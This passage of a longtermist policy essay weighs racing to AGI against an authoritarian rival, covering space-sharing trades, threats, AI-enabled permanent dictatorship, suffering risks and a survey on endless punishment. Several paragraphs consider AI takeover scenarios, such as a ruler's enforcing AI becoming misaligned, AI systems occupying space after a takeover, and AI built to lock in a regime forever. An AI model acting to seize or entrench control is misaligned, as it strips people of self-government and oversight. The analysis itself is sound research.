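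With trade, a shared future would be worth more than a sole ruler's. Most people would have little use for distant galaxies and would sell them cheaply to people whose wants never run out. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists make up about ten in N of the people with nearly linear wants of any kind. If N is 100, altruists might end up with about 10 per cent of space. The sole ruler's future would then be worth a tenth as much as the shared one, R would be 0.1, and the break-even risk in the usual example would be about 30 percentage points. The factor of ten would shrink towards one if great wealth gave everyone linear wants. The comparison also treats the dictator as a random choice, but people who seize power may differ from everyone else.

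A democracy could lose these gains too. A majority might ban whatever a minority values most, or people might vote to show loyalty to their group. The comparison assumes that the democratic future leaves people free to own and trade things.

### Dividing space between rival powers

China and the United States might share space instead of fighting over it. Suppose that value grows in proportion to resources, that the democracy would make full use of its half, and that the authoritarian state would achieve a tenth of what it could with its own. The split is then worth 0.55 of the maximum, the same as an even chance of either side ruling everything. Racing would gain nothing unless it improved one side's odds, and any risk of catastrophe it added would be a pure loss. Suppose instead that the authoritarian state would achieve nothing of value, but that half of space is enough to reach a ceiling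 on value. The split is then worth nearly 1 and the even chance only 0.5.

Trade could make the split more valuable. If the authoritarian state's rulers wanted only a tenth of their half and sold the rest to people who would make full use of it, the future would be worth about 0.955. A race that gave the democracy an 80 per cent chance of ruling everything would be worth 0.82, even if it added no danger. The democracy would need a more than 95 per cent chance of winning for a race to be better than the split.

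The most detailed proposal for cooperation of this kind is Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project set out in its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China jointly track AI chips, inspect each other's data centers and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that every country would probably either give its AI systems its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and that the systems would then bargain over any conflicts. In an epilogue, people receive claims on space, which they can sell, and 10 per cent of resources go to those who behaved altruistically.

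One critic of Plan A worries that such a deal could let a dictator do as he liked with China's share, perhaps forever, and that as many as 10⁵² people might live there. The critic grants that a dictator might not use his share harmfully, but thinks it would be wrong to leave so many people under arbitrary power even if their lives were worth living.

A dictator given a share of space equal to China's share of world population would get about 17 per cent. Measured only by total value, the future would still be good overall unless each galaxy under the dictator were about five times as bad as a galaxy elsewhere was good. Someone who thinks no deal should hand people over to a dictator would object whatever the total.

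Commenters on *AI 2040* had a similar argument about religious and political fanatics. One doubted that it was a good idea to hand over large parts of the universe to such people. Another replied that the scenario forbids slavery and torture, and that the rules might also give people a right to leave. A rule against brainwashing would be harder to write. The AI Futures Project concedes that even defining torture may take advanced AI, and that making AI good enough at philosophy to do this may be very difficult.

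The same defender argued that the obvious alternative to tolerance is "all out memetic war", a fight over whose ideas take over the future. Wars of religion used to be common, and agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other agreements. The defender also doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years. The first objector answered that even with rules against slavery and torture, most of the possible value in those places would go unrealised. Another commenter asked what would stop people from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful, and expected the practice to spread as believers competed to show loyalty. That worry seems stronger for a dictatorship than for a religion, because one ruler could give the order for everyone.

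Plan A's epilogue gives claims to individuals, so a Chinese ruler would not automatically own his citizens' galaxies. He might still buy the claims or pressure citizens to hand them over. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* compares the plan to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control within a decade. It suggests forbidding people to sell their claims, as the law forbids selling organs. A ban would protect citizens, but it would also block bargains like the one over the Milky Way, so if 1 per cent of people were utilitarians, they would be left with 1 per cent of the galaxies.

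### Threats

Bargaining can also make things worse. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. People with the right values may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

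If people carry out their threats, the damage depends on how heavily harm counts relative to good. Suppose that a share t of resources is spent on carrying out threats, that harm counts k times as much as good, and that everything else goes perfectly. The future is then worth (1 − t) − k × t. With t at 1 per cent, it is worth 0.98 if harm and good count equally, 0.89 if harm counts ten times as much, and −0.01 if harm counts a hundred times as much. Forethought thinks that threats could make a future with many bargaining groups worse than extinction.

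Threats can therefore reverse the comparison between one ruler and many. In the earlier example, trade gave the shared future a value of 0.10, against 0.01 for the sole ruler's future. If threats used up 9 per cent of resources and harm counted as much as good, the shared future's value would also fall to 0.01, while the sole ruler's would not change, because a sole ruler has nobody to threaten. It is unclear how likely this is. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth, and little has been published on them, partly because people fear that discussing threats encourages their use.

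Dividing space between states would give a dictator the means to make threats. If defenders have the advantage in space, he could threaten to create enormous suffering inside his own territory, and no other power could reach him. Diplomacy already mixes bargains with threats, and the story *AI 2040* tells about its own plan includes both. In one scene, the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other over AI that keeps learning after release, until Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

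Forethought suggests putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system, an idea that the AI Futures Project had mentioned in passing. The nightwatchman would stay stronger than anything the colony could build. It would protect property and stop anyone from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and it could enforce contracts for people who wanted them enforced. This would take away a dictator's most dangerous threat and make trades like Earl and Andy's possible. The dictator would still be free to waste his galaxies on monuments.

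The proposal has serious drawbacks. It would lock in a code of law that might be mistaken, and one bug in identical nightwatchmen could endanger every colony at once. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea unless there were strong guarantees that the system would enforce only the narrow code. A dictator would also have to accept a power above his own, and he might agree to that only while he still had something to gain from a deal.

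Forethought notes that people who aren't yet rich can get most of what they want from goods that add little value beyond a certain amount, and that once they have those goods, only their linear wants remain. This is a reason to bargain early. The ruler in the first example might sell his claim to distant galaxies for a palace today, but refuse any price once he had $1 trillion. But Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, so that early choices don't force civilization onto one path. A temporary treaty is safer if its terms are bad, but it can't permanently buy out a dictator's claim.

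## Whether a permanent dictatorship would cost as much as extinction

A dictator who signed no treaty to share the future and sold no claims to it could end up controlling much or all of it. The loss would depend on how long his regime lasted and what share of the possible value it destroyed. In the long run, a brutal regime that falls can destroy far less value than a permanent one whose subjects live comfortably.

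### How long the regime would have to last

A regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling in each century lasts about 1,000 years on average. Even if it wastes everything in that time, it costs only about a millionth of a billion-year future, as in the earlier calculation. More generally, if h is the chance of falling per century and T is the length of the future in centuries, the share of the future that the regime wastes is, on average, about

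(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

The table applies this to a billion years, so T is ten million. The last column uses the usual race example.

| Chance of falling per century | Average life of the regime | Share of the future wasted | Break-even risk (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 0.01% | 0.003 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million years | 10% | 2.8 |
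| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 63% | 20 |
| 0 | no end | 100% | 34 |

A regime would have to be almost impossible to remove for the loss to come close to that from extinction. Nobody knows which row would describe a dictatorship with advanced AI, and even a small chance of the last row would make up most of the expected loss. Someone who gives the first row a 99 per cent chance and the last row a 1 per cent chance should expect to lose about 1 per cent of the future, ten thousand times the loss in the first row.

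In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. By the table's standards, lasting 1,000 years is very short, so his 5 per cent is an upper limit on the chance of a permanent regime emerging in the next 1,000 years. If one in five of the regimes that lasted that long never fell, the chance would be 1 per cent.

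A regime could also fall and still permanently affect what came after it. If its rulers spent 1,000 years wiping out rival traditions and filling other star systems with loyal colonists, humanity might do 10 per cent worse for the rest of time. R would then be 0.9, as it is for a regime that lasts 100 million years. For this reason, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats the survival of a ruler's values as much more important than the survival of the ruler or his government. It adds that whether America or China became the dominant power could change the expected value of the future, even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition.

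### What has ended past dictatorships

In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter, Caplan wrote that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began opening the economy. Mao's party is still in power, though, so a ruler's death can soften a regime without ending it.

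Advanced AI could remove this limit. Forethought imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AI system to imitate him closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and made enough copies of himself to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. There would have been no struggle over the succession, because every possible successor would have been a copy of him. Medicine that stopped ageing would keep a ruler from dying of old age, but it would not fill his government with copies of himself or rule out a succession struggle.

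A ruler who didn't want to live forever could have an AI system enforce his rules after his death. He would train it to understand a constitution, make enforcing that constitution its goal, and give it authority over every police and military robot. He would store copies in many places so that no single attack could destroy it. If later versions learned and changed, the system could reload the original and ask it whether they still followed the constitution. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle a Supreme Court case. A coup would be hard to stage, because plotters need soldiers who are willing to change sides.

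Revolts need unhappy people, and future rulers may be able to choose what their subjects want. Most new minds will probably be AI systems that somebody designs, and parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. Forethought therefore expects the population of a future dictatorship to support it sincerely. A ruler with that support wouldn't need to spy on anyone, so a permanent dictatorship might not be totalitarian. People could also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot might make himself unable to doubt, and a party member might do the same to prove his loyalty.

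The remaining danger to a dictatorship is defeat by outsiders, which would disappear if one state ruled the world. Caplan thought that keeping many independent countries was the best protection, partly because governments that compete for people and capital have to treat both better. He put the chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall over the next 1,000 years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. This is awkward for people who want to race, because an American victory that gave one government uncontested power would also reduce the number of independent powers towards one. A dictatorship might also last without ruling the world. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, each power could keep whatever it first claimed.

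In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values without error. They think institutions built on AGI could, with high probability, pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

No ruler would need all of this at the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, then uses those 20 to become secure for the next 40. After 27 such stages it has lasted more than a billion years. Its chance of surviving all 27 is 25 per cent if it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, 76 per cent if that chance is 99 per cent, and 6 per cent if it is 90 per cent. With a steady 0.1 per cent risk of collapse each century, the chance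 of lasting that long would be practically zero. So whether permanence is likely depends less on how secure a regime is at first than on whether it keeps getting more secure.

### Why the regime might fall anyway

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, leans towards persistence skepticism, which MacAskill and Assadi reject. On this view, the effects of nearly everything except extinction fade. Hutchinson accepts that immortal rulers would make lock-in easier, but points out that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and that AI would bring a lot of new technology very quickly.

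Forethought replies that the upheaval will end and civilization will settle into a stable state. It argues that once a civilization has discovered every important technology, no new invention could be used to overthrow its rulers, and superintelligent advisers will help them avoid mistakes. Both sides could be right, because a regime would benefit from that stability only if it first survived the upheaval.

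In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that even a power that dominated the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". This is a good objection to the word "permanent", but in the table, a regime that lasts a billion years on average still wastes 63 per cent of the future. Meeting aliens also wouldn't necessarily restore the opportunities humanity had lost.

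The strongest doubts are political. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib note that the argument in *AGI and Lock-In* assumes a single dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They think elections, separation of powers and individual rights exist largely to prevent one, and they see no obvious way AGI would lead to one in a liberal democracy. Rulers might also have to bargain with AI agents that have their own goals, and new weapons could become cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten the state.

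These points are more reassuring about America than about China. If AGI emerges in a one-party state, there may be no elections or independent courts to stop the party from using it. Forethought also expects a small lead in AI to grow quickly into a decisive one. If that's right, the absence of dominant institutions in the past would be weak evidence about the future.

Lock-in also depends on alignment, because the enforcing system has to keep its original goal through every change. A ruler who got this wrong would have handed his army to a misaligned AI. People who expect alignment to be very hard should therefore doubt that a dictator could make his rule permanent, and worry that he would cause an AI takeover by trying. A commenter on Hutchinson's post similarly argues that a totalitarian ruler might bring a takeover closer by giving AI more control in order to stay in power.

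### Whether extinction is permanent

If humans died out, another civilization might replace ours. Forethought puts the chance that another species on Earth would develop a technological civilization at more than 50 per cent, provided that most other mammals survived. If no species did, it puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. Together these give about a 75 per cent chance of a replacement. If replacements were as good as humanity on average, extinction would reduce the future's expected value by only a quarter. A permanent dictatorship that spread through space would occupy the regions the replacements would have used, so it would be worse than extinction if it wasted more than a quarter of the future's value.

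These odds are guesses, and they apply to extinction from something like an engineered plague. After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably occupy the space themselves.

The effect of preventing extinction may not last either. Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, points out that saving humanity now affects the distant future only if the risk of extinction later falls to a very low level and stays there. Otherwise it only delays extinction. This also changes the duration calculation. If humanity faced a steady 10 per cent chance of extinction each century, its future would average 1,000 years. A regime with the same chance of falling each century would last about half that long, so R would be 0.5 and the break-even risk would be 15 points instead of almost nothing.

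People who expect the risk to fall usually argue that humanity will spread through space until no single disaster can reach everyone. Millwood adds that this spread might also protect humanity's ideas and social structures. Oscar Delaney, another commenter, thinks the first missions to other galaxies will probably lock in whatever values and institutions they carry. Hutchinson had expected faster probes to overtake the early ones, but she concedes that very rapid technological progress could change this.

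In the same discussion, MacAskill estimates a less than 1 per cent chance that some event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization above 50 per cent, though somewhat lower if the effect has to be predictable. The second category includes AI takeover and both good and bad constitutions, so his figure is not an estimate of the risk from dictatorship.

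### What a secure Communist Party might do

Delaney, who works on international AI governance, also considers what share of the future's value a dictatorship would destroy. He does so in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), written under the name OscarD (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). He takes a roughly utilitarian view, and says that anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake should expect a considerably worse result than he does.

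He begins with the Party's persecution of minorities such as Tibetans and Uyghurs. In a CCP-led future, he expects nearly everyone, whether biological or digital, to be culturally Han Chinese, because the state may assimilate minorities by force or give them little part in settling space. He considers this deeply tragic, but thinks it would affect a tiny share of the trillions of people who might live. Many non-utilitarians would reject this reasoning because it gives almost no weight to the disappearance of whole cultures.

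He then suggests that repression might ease. Rulers police speech because they fear losing power, so if everyone knew that drones could stop any violent uprising, the Party might have less reason to fear protest and could leave people alone unless they took up arms. Delaney is far from confident about this. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when they were secure, and freedom to say things that can't change anything may not be worth much. Economic planning might also work better than it used to, since a superintelligence could probably avoid a disaster like the Great Leap Forward.

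He tentatively concludes that the average subject would be fairly well off, but he expects moral progress to suffer under the CCP. In recent centuries people have given more weight to the interests of peasants, women, minorities, animals and future generations, and it seems to him that most of this change began in the West. The best futures may require much more of it. If there is a moral truth, he expects it to look strange by the standards of every current ideology, and he thinks a society open to new ideas is more likely to find it than one or a few leaders who don't need to listen to anyone. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and does much better on liberalism and pluralism, which suggests to him that the problem is the system of government. The comparison is useful, but Taiwan is one case and differs from the mainland in other ways too.

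Delaney says that the gap between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be astronomical, but doesn't estimate R. His argument shows that a CCP-led future would be worse only if a democracy would use its freedom to find something better. Suppose that an excellent future is worth 1 and a comfortable one 0.1. If a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the excellent future and the CCP has a 5 per cent chance, R is 0.52 and the break-even risk is 14 points. If their chances are 5 and 1 per cent, R is 0.75 and the break-even risk is 7 points, because both will probably reach only the comfortable future. If the comfortable future is worth only 0.01, R in this second case falls to 0.33.

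Several commenters thought Delaney had made the CCP look too fixed or the West too good. One of them, titotal, argued that the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in the past century, and that advanced AI might change it again, for example by giving people more time for moral philosophy. Delaney answered that rulers could use superintelligence to prevent such change unless they deliberately welcomed it. Another commenter asked whether America would still be a liberal democracy once it had AGI. Delaney accepted that the danger was real, but preferred a country that might decline to one that was already autocratic.

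Wei Dai, a commenter who leans slightly towards a CCP-dominated future, doubted that markets would preserve many independent points of view under either government. He expects every decision-maker in an advanced economy to be a copy of one central AI or to share its values, because this is cheaper than managing agents with conflicting aims. If he is right, the West might lose the pluralism that Delaney's case depends on. Owen Cotton-Barratt made the related point that if a few people hold power, what matters is how they work out what to do, including whether they would use technology to become wiser.

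Joseph Chu questioned the assumption that only the West has something to contribute. Mohism, an ancient Chinese philosophy, judged actions by their consequences and stressed equality long before utilitarianism. Chu also thought that a party that still calls itself communist might share the benefits of AI more widely than American companies would. Delaney worried that unless people kept political power, a state would stop looking after them once it no longer needed their work, but he guessed that the CCP would still care enough to provide for them.

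Delaney was "fairly confident" that a US-led future would be better by his values, but quite uncertain how much better. He said he had no particular expertise on China and that his claim about Chinese moral philosophy rested on his impressions. His essay gives reasons to think R is below 1, but doesn't show that it is close to 0.

### What democratic institutions might preserve

Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy depends much less on moral progress. They define liberalism as a market economy under democratic government and argue that adapting it is a better way to manage the far future than designing a new system. They argue that Marx correctly identified pressures towards low wages and concentrated wealth but failed to foresee how democracies would respond with welfare states and laws against monopoly.

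Part of their argument is that a leader who wants to stay in office has to satisfy the smallest group whose support is enough to keep him there. Suppose he has $1 billion to spend. If he depends on 10,000 officers and officials, he can give them $100,000 each. If he depends on 500 million voters, he can give them only $2 each, and will probably win more support by paying for schools or research that benefit everyone.

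They also argue that democracies correct mistakes. Voters may not know which policy is best, but they can notice that things are going badly and remove the people responsible. This advantage should grow if the future is hard to predict and if bad rulers could otherwise hold power for centuries. Elections could also make promises to share wealth more credible, because a rich elite can withdraw a concession once the danger of revolt has passed but would find it harder to take away the vote. If AI ended the danger of revolt, dictators would lose one of their main reasons to share anything.

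Critics worry that democracies would change too, because a government funded by taxes on AI has little reason to listen to citizens whose labour it doesn't need. Goldstein and Salib reply that this theory applies to states like the Gulf monarchies, which own their oil and sell it abroad. Where private citizens own the AI systems, the government still needs their cooperation, and elected leaders have an incentive to tax a small group of owners for everyone else's benefit. This reply is persuasive as long as elections are fair, but it applies less well to a government that has AI police and wants to stop holding elections.

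Their approach differs from proposals to plan for the best possible future. They imagine a small group with good morals that tries to seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of producing a future worth 50 per cent of the maximum. The plan's expected value is 10 per cent, so a liberal society that reliably achieved 15 per cent would be better, even with no chance of reaching 50. They are also wary of a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend centuries working out what it values before doing anything irreversible. At 3 per cent annual growth, an economy becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect before such a change would have to forbid ordinary growth.

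Adapting democracy could still require radical changes. Copying an AI system is cheap, so if each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could buy an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the share of votes that AI systems hold, limiting their reproduction, or refusing votes to systems that only do what their owners want.

They compare liberalism with other ways of running the future in general and don't estimate how much would be lost under China's system. But their argument supports Delaney's conclusion for people who are sceptical about moral progress. A democracy that never discovered a moral truth could still avoid some of the waste that a dictator would have no reason to notice.

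### When the loss counts as an existential catastrophe

R is about 1 − Q × S, where Q is the chance that an authoritarian lead becomes permanent and S is the share of value that such a regime would lose compared with a future led by one's own side. This ignores regimes that fall without lasting effects. The table gives the break-even risk in percentage points for the usual example.

| Chance of permanence (Q) | S = 10% | S = 50% | S = 90% |
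| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 7 | 13 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 13 | 26 |

Delaney's comfortable but stagnant future could belong in any of the three columns, depending on one's moral view. Toby Ord counts an enforced, unrecoverable dystopia as an existential risk, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. That clearly covers a regime that keeps its subjects miserable forever, but a comfortable one is harder to classify.

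On a linear view, a permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe if the Party used only a small part of the available resources or used them badly. But this standard compares the outcome with the best that humanity could have achieved, while R compares it with what a democracy would have achieved. If the democracy would have reached 10 per cent of the best future and the dictatorship 8 per cent, both futures would be existential catastrophes, yet R would be 0.8. Calling a permanent dictatorship an existential catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify a race against it.

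If there is a low limit to how good a future can be, the comfortable future loses little, and a dictatorship would be catastrophic only if it made people's lives bad. The same is true if a good life means getting what one wants, which is how Goldstein and Salib measure the success of markets. By this measure, people whom a ruler had designed to want only what he gave them would have very good lives. Many people would regard that as a reason to reject the measure.

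People who value self-government for its own sake, or the progress towards a just world that mattered to Parfit's second group, would see the comfortable dictatorship as a great loss however happy its subjects were. But even they might prefer it to extinction if they thought the subjects' lives were still worth living, as McMahan assumed of most lives under Soviet rule. Caplan was less sure that extinction would be worse. He pointed out that three quarters of Cambodians survived three years of the Khmer Rouge, the deadliest totalitarian regime relative to its population, but added that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction".

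## Futures worse than extinction

Caplan's remark about an eternity of totalitarianism exposes a weakness in the argument from extinction. That argument depends on extinction being the worst possible outcome. If extinction is worth 0 and the best human-led future is worth 1, every other human-led future falls between them, and no two can differ by more than 1. This limit fails if some human-led futures are worse than extinction. Futures worth 1 and −1 differ by 2, while replacing the better one with extinction loses only 1.

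A future would most likely be worse than extinction because of what is called a suffering risk, a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. The suffering could come from cruelty, neglect, or threats that somebody carries out. Waste alone can't make a future worse than extinction. A galaxy full of a dictator's monuments may be worthless, but nobody suffers in it.

### Rulers who want others to suffer

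*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Clare Harris et al., 2026) argues that the worst dangers come from ideological fanatics, whom it defines as people who are certain that one authority is always right, hate everyone outside their group, and will use any means to win. It attributes 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatics. Totalitarian regimes caused 60 per cent of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes 30 per cent and democracies less than 3 per cent. Many of the classifications are uncertain. The difference per person is also smaller, because most people lived under undemocratic governments for most of that period. Death counts also leave out much of the harm. North Korea's government has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but most of its 26 million subjects live in poverty and fear.

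Regimes have often tortured prisoners to frighten others or to get information. Harris and her co-authors think that the cruelty in the Nazi camps, the Soviet Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison went beyond what those purposes required. They suspect that retributivism, the belief that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, was also a motive. Most people are retributivists to some degree, but they want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers, and not forever. A fanatic may believe that everyone who disagrees with him deserves endless punishment, and advanced AI could make such punishment easy to carry out.

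Some rulers are both malevolent and fanatical. Malevolent people have strong traits of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). They usually put themselves first, whereas many fanatics act from sincere conviction and would die for their cause. A conqueror who only wants territory might sell some of it, as the selfish rulers in the earlier examples would. But no arrangement could satisfy both Jews and a Nazi who wants to eliminate them, and fanatics often regard compromise as betrayal.

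Reflection might not help either. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were humble enough to look for their own errors, and he thought a group able to align a superintelligence might need such humility. Harris and her co-authors reply that fanatics could steal the technology, and they doubt that a fanatic would want to learn that he was wrong. They imagine a theocratic leader who has overseen thousands of executions and gains control of a superintelligence. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that served his deepest wishes might spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs.

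One reader of the study objected that Genghis Khan did enormous harm without much ideology, and that the main cause of atrocities is an imbalance of power. The reply was that American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 was unusually peaceful, so the values of whoever holds power matter most. The reader answered that any great imbalance is dangerous because values can drift. If so, Goldstein and Salib's point that voters can remove bad leaders is an argument against even a kind dictator.

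None of this shows that China's government would be cruel on a cosmic scale. Harris and her co-authors count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly fanatical states, which together have about 2 per cent of the world's people. They think China's Communist Party long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatism, although it remains authoritarian and enforces ideological conformity.

### A survey about endless punishment

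Harris and her co-authors had assumed that hardly anyone would want to punish people forever. To test this, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever; that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever; and that they themselves would create such a system if they could.

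Because people often answer such questions carelessly, the main result counted only respondents who agreed and also met two other conditions. When asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, they had to choose "Forever", the last of 11 options. On another question, they had to say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves such pain forever. Harris and her co-authors call people who met all three conditions "consistent and concerning".

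The researchers kept 1,084 respondents, about 35 per cent, who had passed two attention checks, said they had answered with complete honesty, and given a plausible age. Respondents' answers also had to be roughly consistent: the share of humanity they thought deserved extremely happy lives and the share they thought deserved endless pain could not add up to more than 110 per cent.

The table gives the percentages who met all three conditions, and the much higher percentages who simply agreed with each statement.

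| Statement | All three conditions: US, UK, Pakistan | All three conditions: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Agreed with the statement: US, UK | Agreed with the statement: the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People should create hell | 11–14 | 19–25 | 18–20 | 51–57 |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11 | 19–24 | 13–18 | 39–53 |
| Would create such a system | 7–11 | 16–23 | 15 | 35–52 |

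The survey came up in the argument about China in the comments under Delaney's essay. Wei Dai had pointed out that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West. A co-author of the survey replied that about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with about 10 to 14 per cent of Americans, even though most Chinese people are atheists or agnostics. The co-author said the results, if they held up, would count against a future led by China.

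A commenter then noticed the seemingly absurd result that a quarter of Chinese respondents appeared to think at least 58 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. That figure came from a table of 2,980 people that included careless respondents, and it falls to 10 per cent in the filtered sample. The commenter replied that such a large drop suggests the Chinese respondents were less careful than the Americans and British, so even the filtered Chinese answers might be less reliable. The commenter suggested estimating how many people were careless from the time they took over each question.

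Harris replied that the survey hadn't recorded those times, and that she didn't accept the assumptions such a model would need. She added that people answering at random would be very unlikely to meet all three conditions, and that the share who met them hardly changed when she removed every filter.

Her point about random answers is easy to check. Someone who clicks at random agrees with a statement 43 per cent of the time, chooses "Forever" one time in 11, and almost always picks at least 1 per cent. The chance of doing all three is about 4 per cent, so random answers would lower the Chinese figure. But they could badly distort the last column of the table, because random clickers agree with any statement so often. Careless people who agree with everything and pick the last option are a bigger problem for the main result, though the 110 per cent rule should have caught some of them.

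The comparison between countries has other weaknesses. According to a footnote in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one survey company recruited the American and British respondents for the figures on single statements, and another recruited those in the other four countries. Only 13 per cent of Pakistani respondents passed the filters. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 180, and the gap of 5 or 6 points between China and the United States would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less punitive results. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that a minority in every country says it wants endless punishment than it is of a difference between China and the United States.

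Other evidence gives a little support for a difference. Jiang, Lambert and colleagues (2010), in *Death Penalty Views in China, Japan and the U.S.*, used 2005 data on college students and found that support for the death penalty was highest in China and lowest in the United States. But the Chinese and Japanese students were also more likely than the American students to believe that it deters crime, and someone can support it for that reason without wanting anyone to suffer for its own sake.

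Even if the survey figures are accurate, the number of people who must agree before a government acts may matter more than their nationality. Suppose 17.5 per cent of Chinese people and 12 per cent of Americans would really create such a system. A ruler chosen at random from China would then have a 17.5 per cent chance of creating it, and one from the United States a 12 per cent chance. If the decision needed a majority of nine randomly chosen people, the chances would fall to about 1.1 and 0.2 per cent. Real rulers aren't random citizens, and few people who agree with a survey statement would act on it. But Harris and her co-authors note that powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as easy as answering a survey.

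### Beings that cannot protest

Suffering can happen without anyone wanting it. Farmers don't keep chickens in cages to hurt them, and most people who buy the eggs would prefer the birds to be comfortable if it cost nothing.

Harris and her co-authors expect intentional harm to matter more in the long run, because technology tends to reduce harm that nobody intends, such as disease and starvation. Factory farming, which they call arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, is a strong counterexample, because better technology made it possible to keep far more animals in bad conditions. Digital minds could suffer in the same way if they did more useful work when they were miserable. Harris and her co-authors suggest that fanatical regimes might exploit digital minds like this for economic gain, but a company in a democracy could have the same motive.

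Delaney expects Western countries to be more willing than China to extend moral concern to animals, which could matter a great deal if the future contains vast numbers of animals or digital minds. He concedes that America's factory farming is awful too. If he is right, the risk of neglecting these beings is a reason to prefer an American lead, though not a strong one.

Neglect can also lower R when both governments are equally guilty. A shared flaw cancels out of R if it multiplies the value of each future, as in the earlier model with several factors, but shared suffering does not cancel if it is subtracted from the good. Suppose one's own side would produce goods worth 1 and the rival goods worth 0.8. R is then 0.8, and the break-even risk in the usual example is 5.6 percentage points. If both sides also ran the same farms of suffering digital minds, and this reduced the value of each future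 by 0.6, the futures would be worth 0.4 and 0.2. R would fall to 0.5 and the break-even risk would rise to 15 points, because survival would be worth less while the political difference stayed at 0.2. If the suffering reduced the value of each future by 0.9, the rival's future would be worth −0.1, which is worse than extinction, even though the rival treated the digital minds no worse than one's own side did.

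Threats are the remaining cause of such futures. Harris and her co-authors add that people tend to believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises, which makes peaceful bargains with him harder.

### How likely such a future would have to be

Let q be the chance that the rival's future turns out terribly, with a value of −B, and let G be its value otherwise. Then

R = (1 − q) × G − q × B

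Extinction is better in expectation than the rival's future when R is below 0, which happens when q is greater than G / (G + B). The table gives this threshold for several values of G and B.

| Value of the terrible future | G = 0.95 | G = 0.5 | G = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 49% | 33% | 9% |
| −10 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| −100 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| −1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

On a symmetric view, which gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, a future valued at −1 contains as much misery as one's own side would create happiness. Someone who holds this view and thinks the rival would usually do nearly as well as their own side should prefer extinction to a future led by the rival only if the terrible future has a chance of about 50% or more. That estimate seems far too pessimistic about China.

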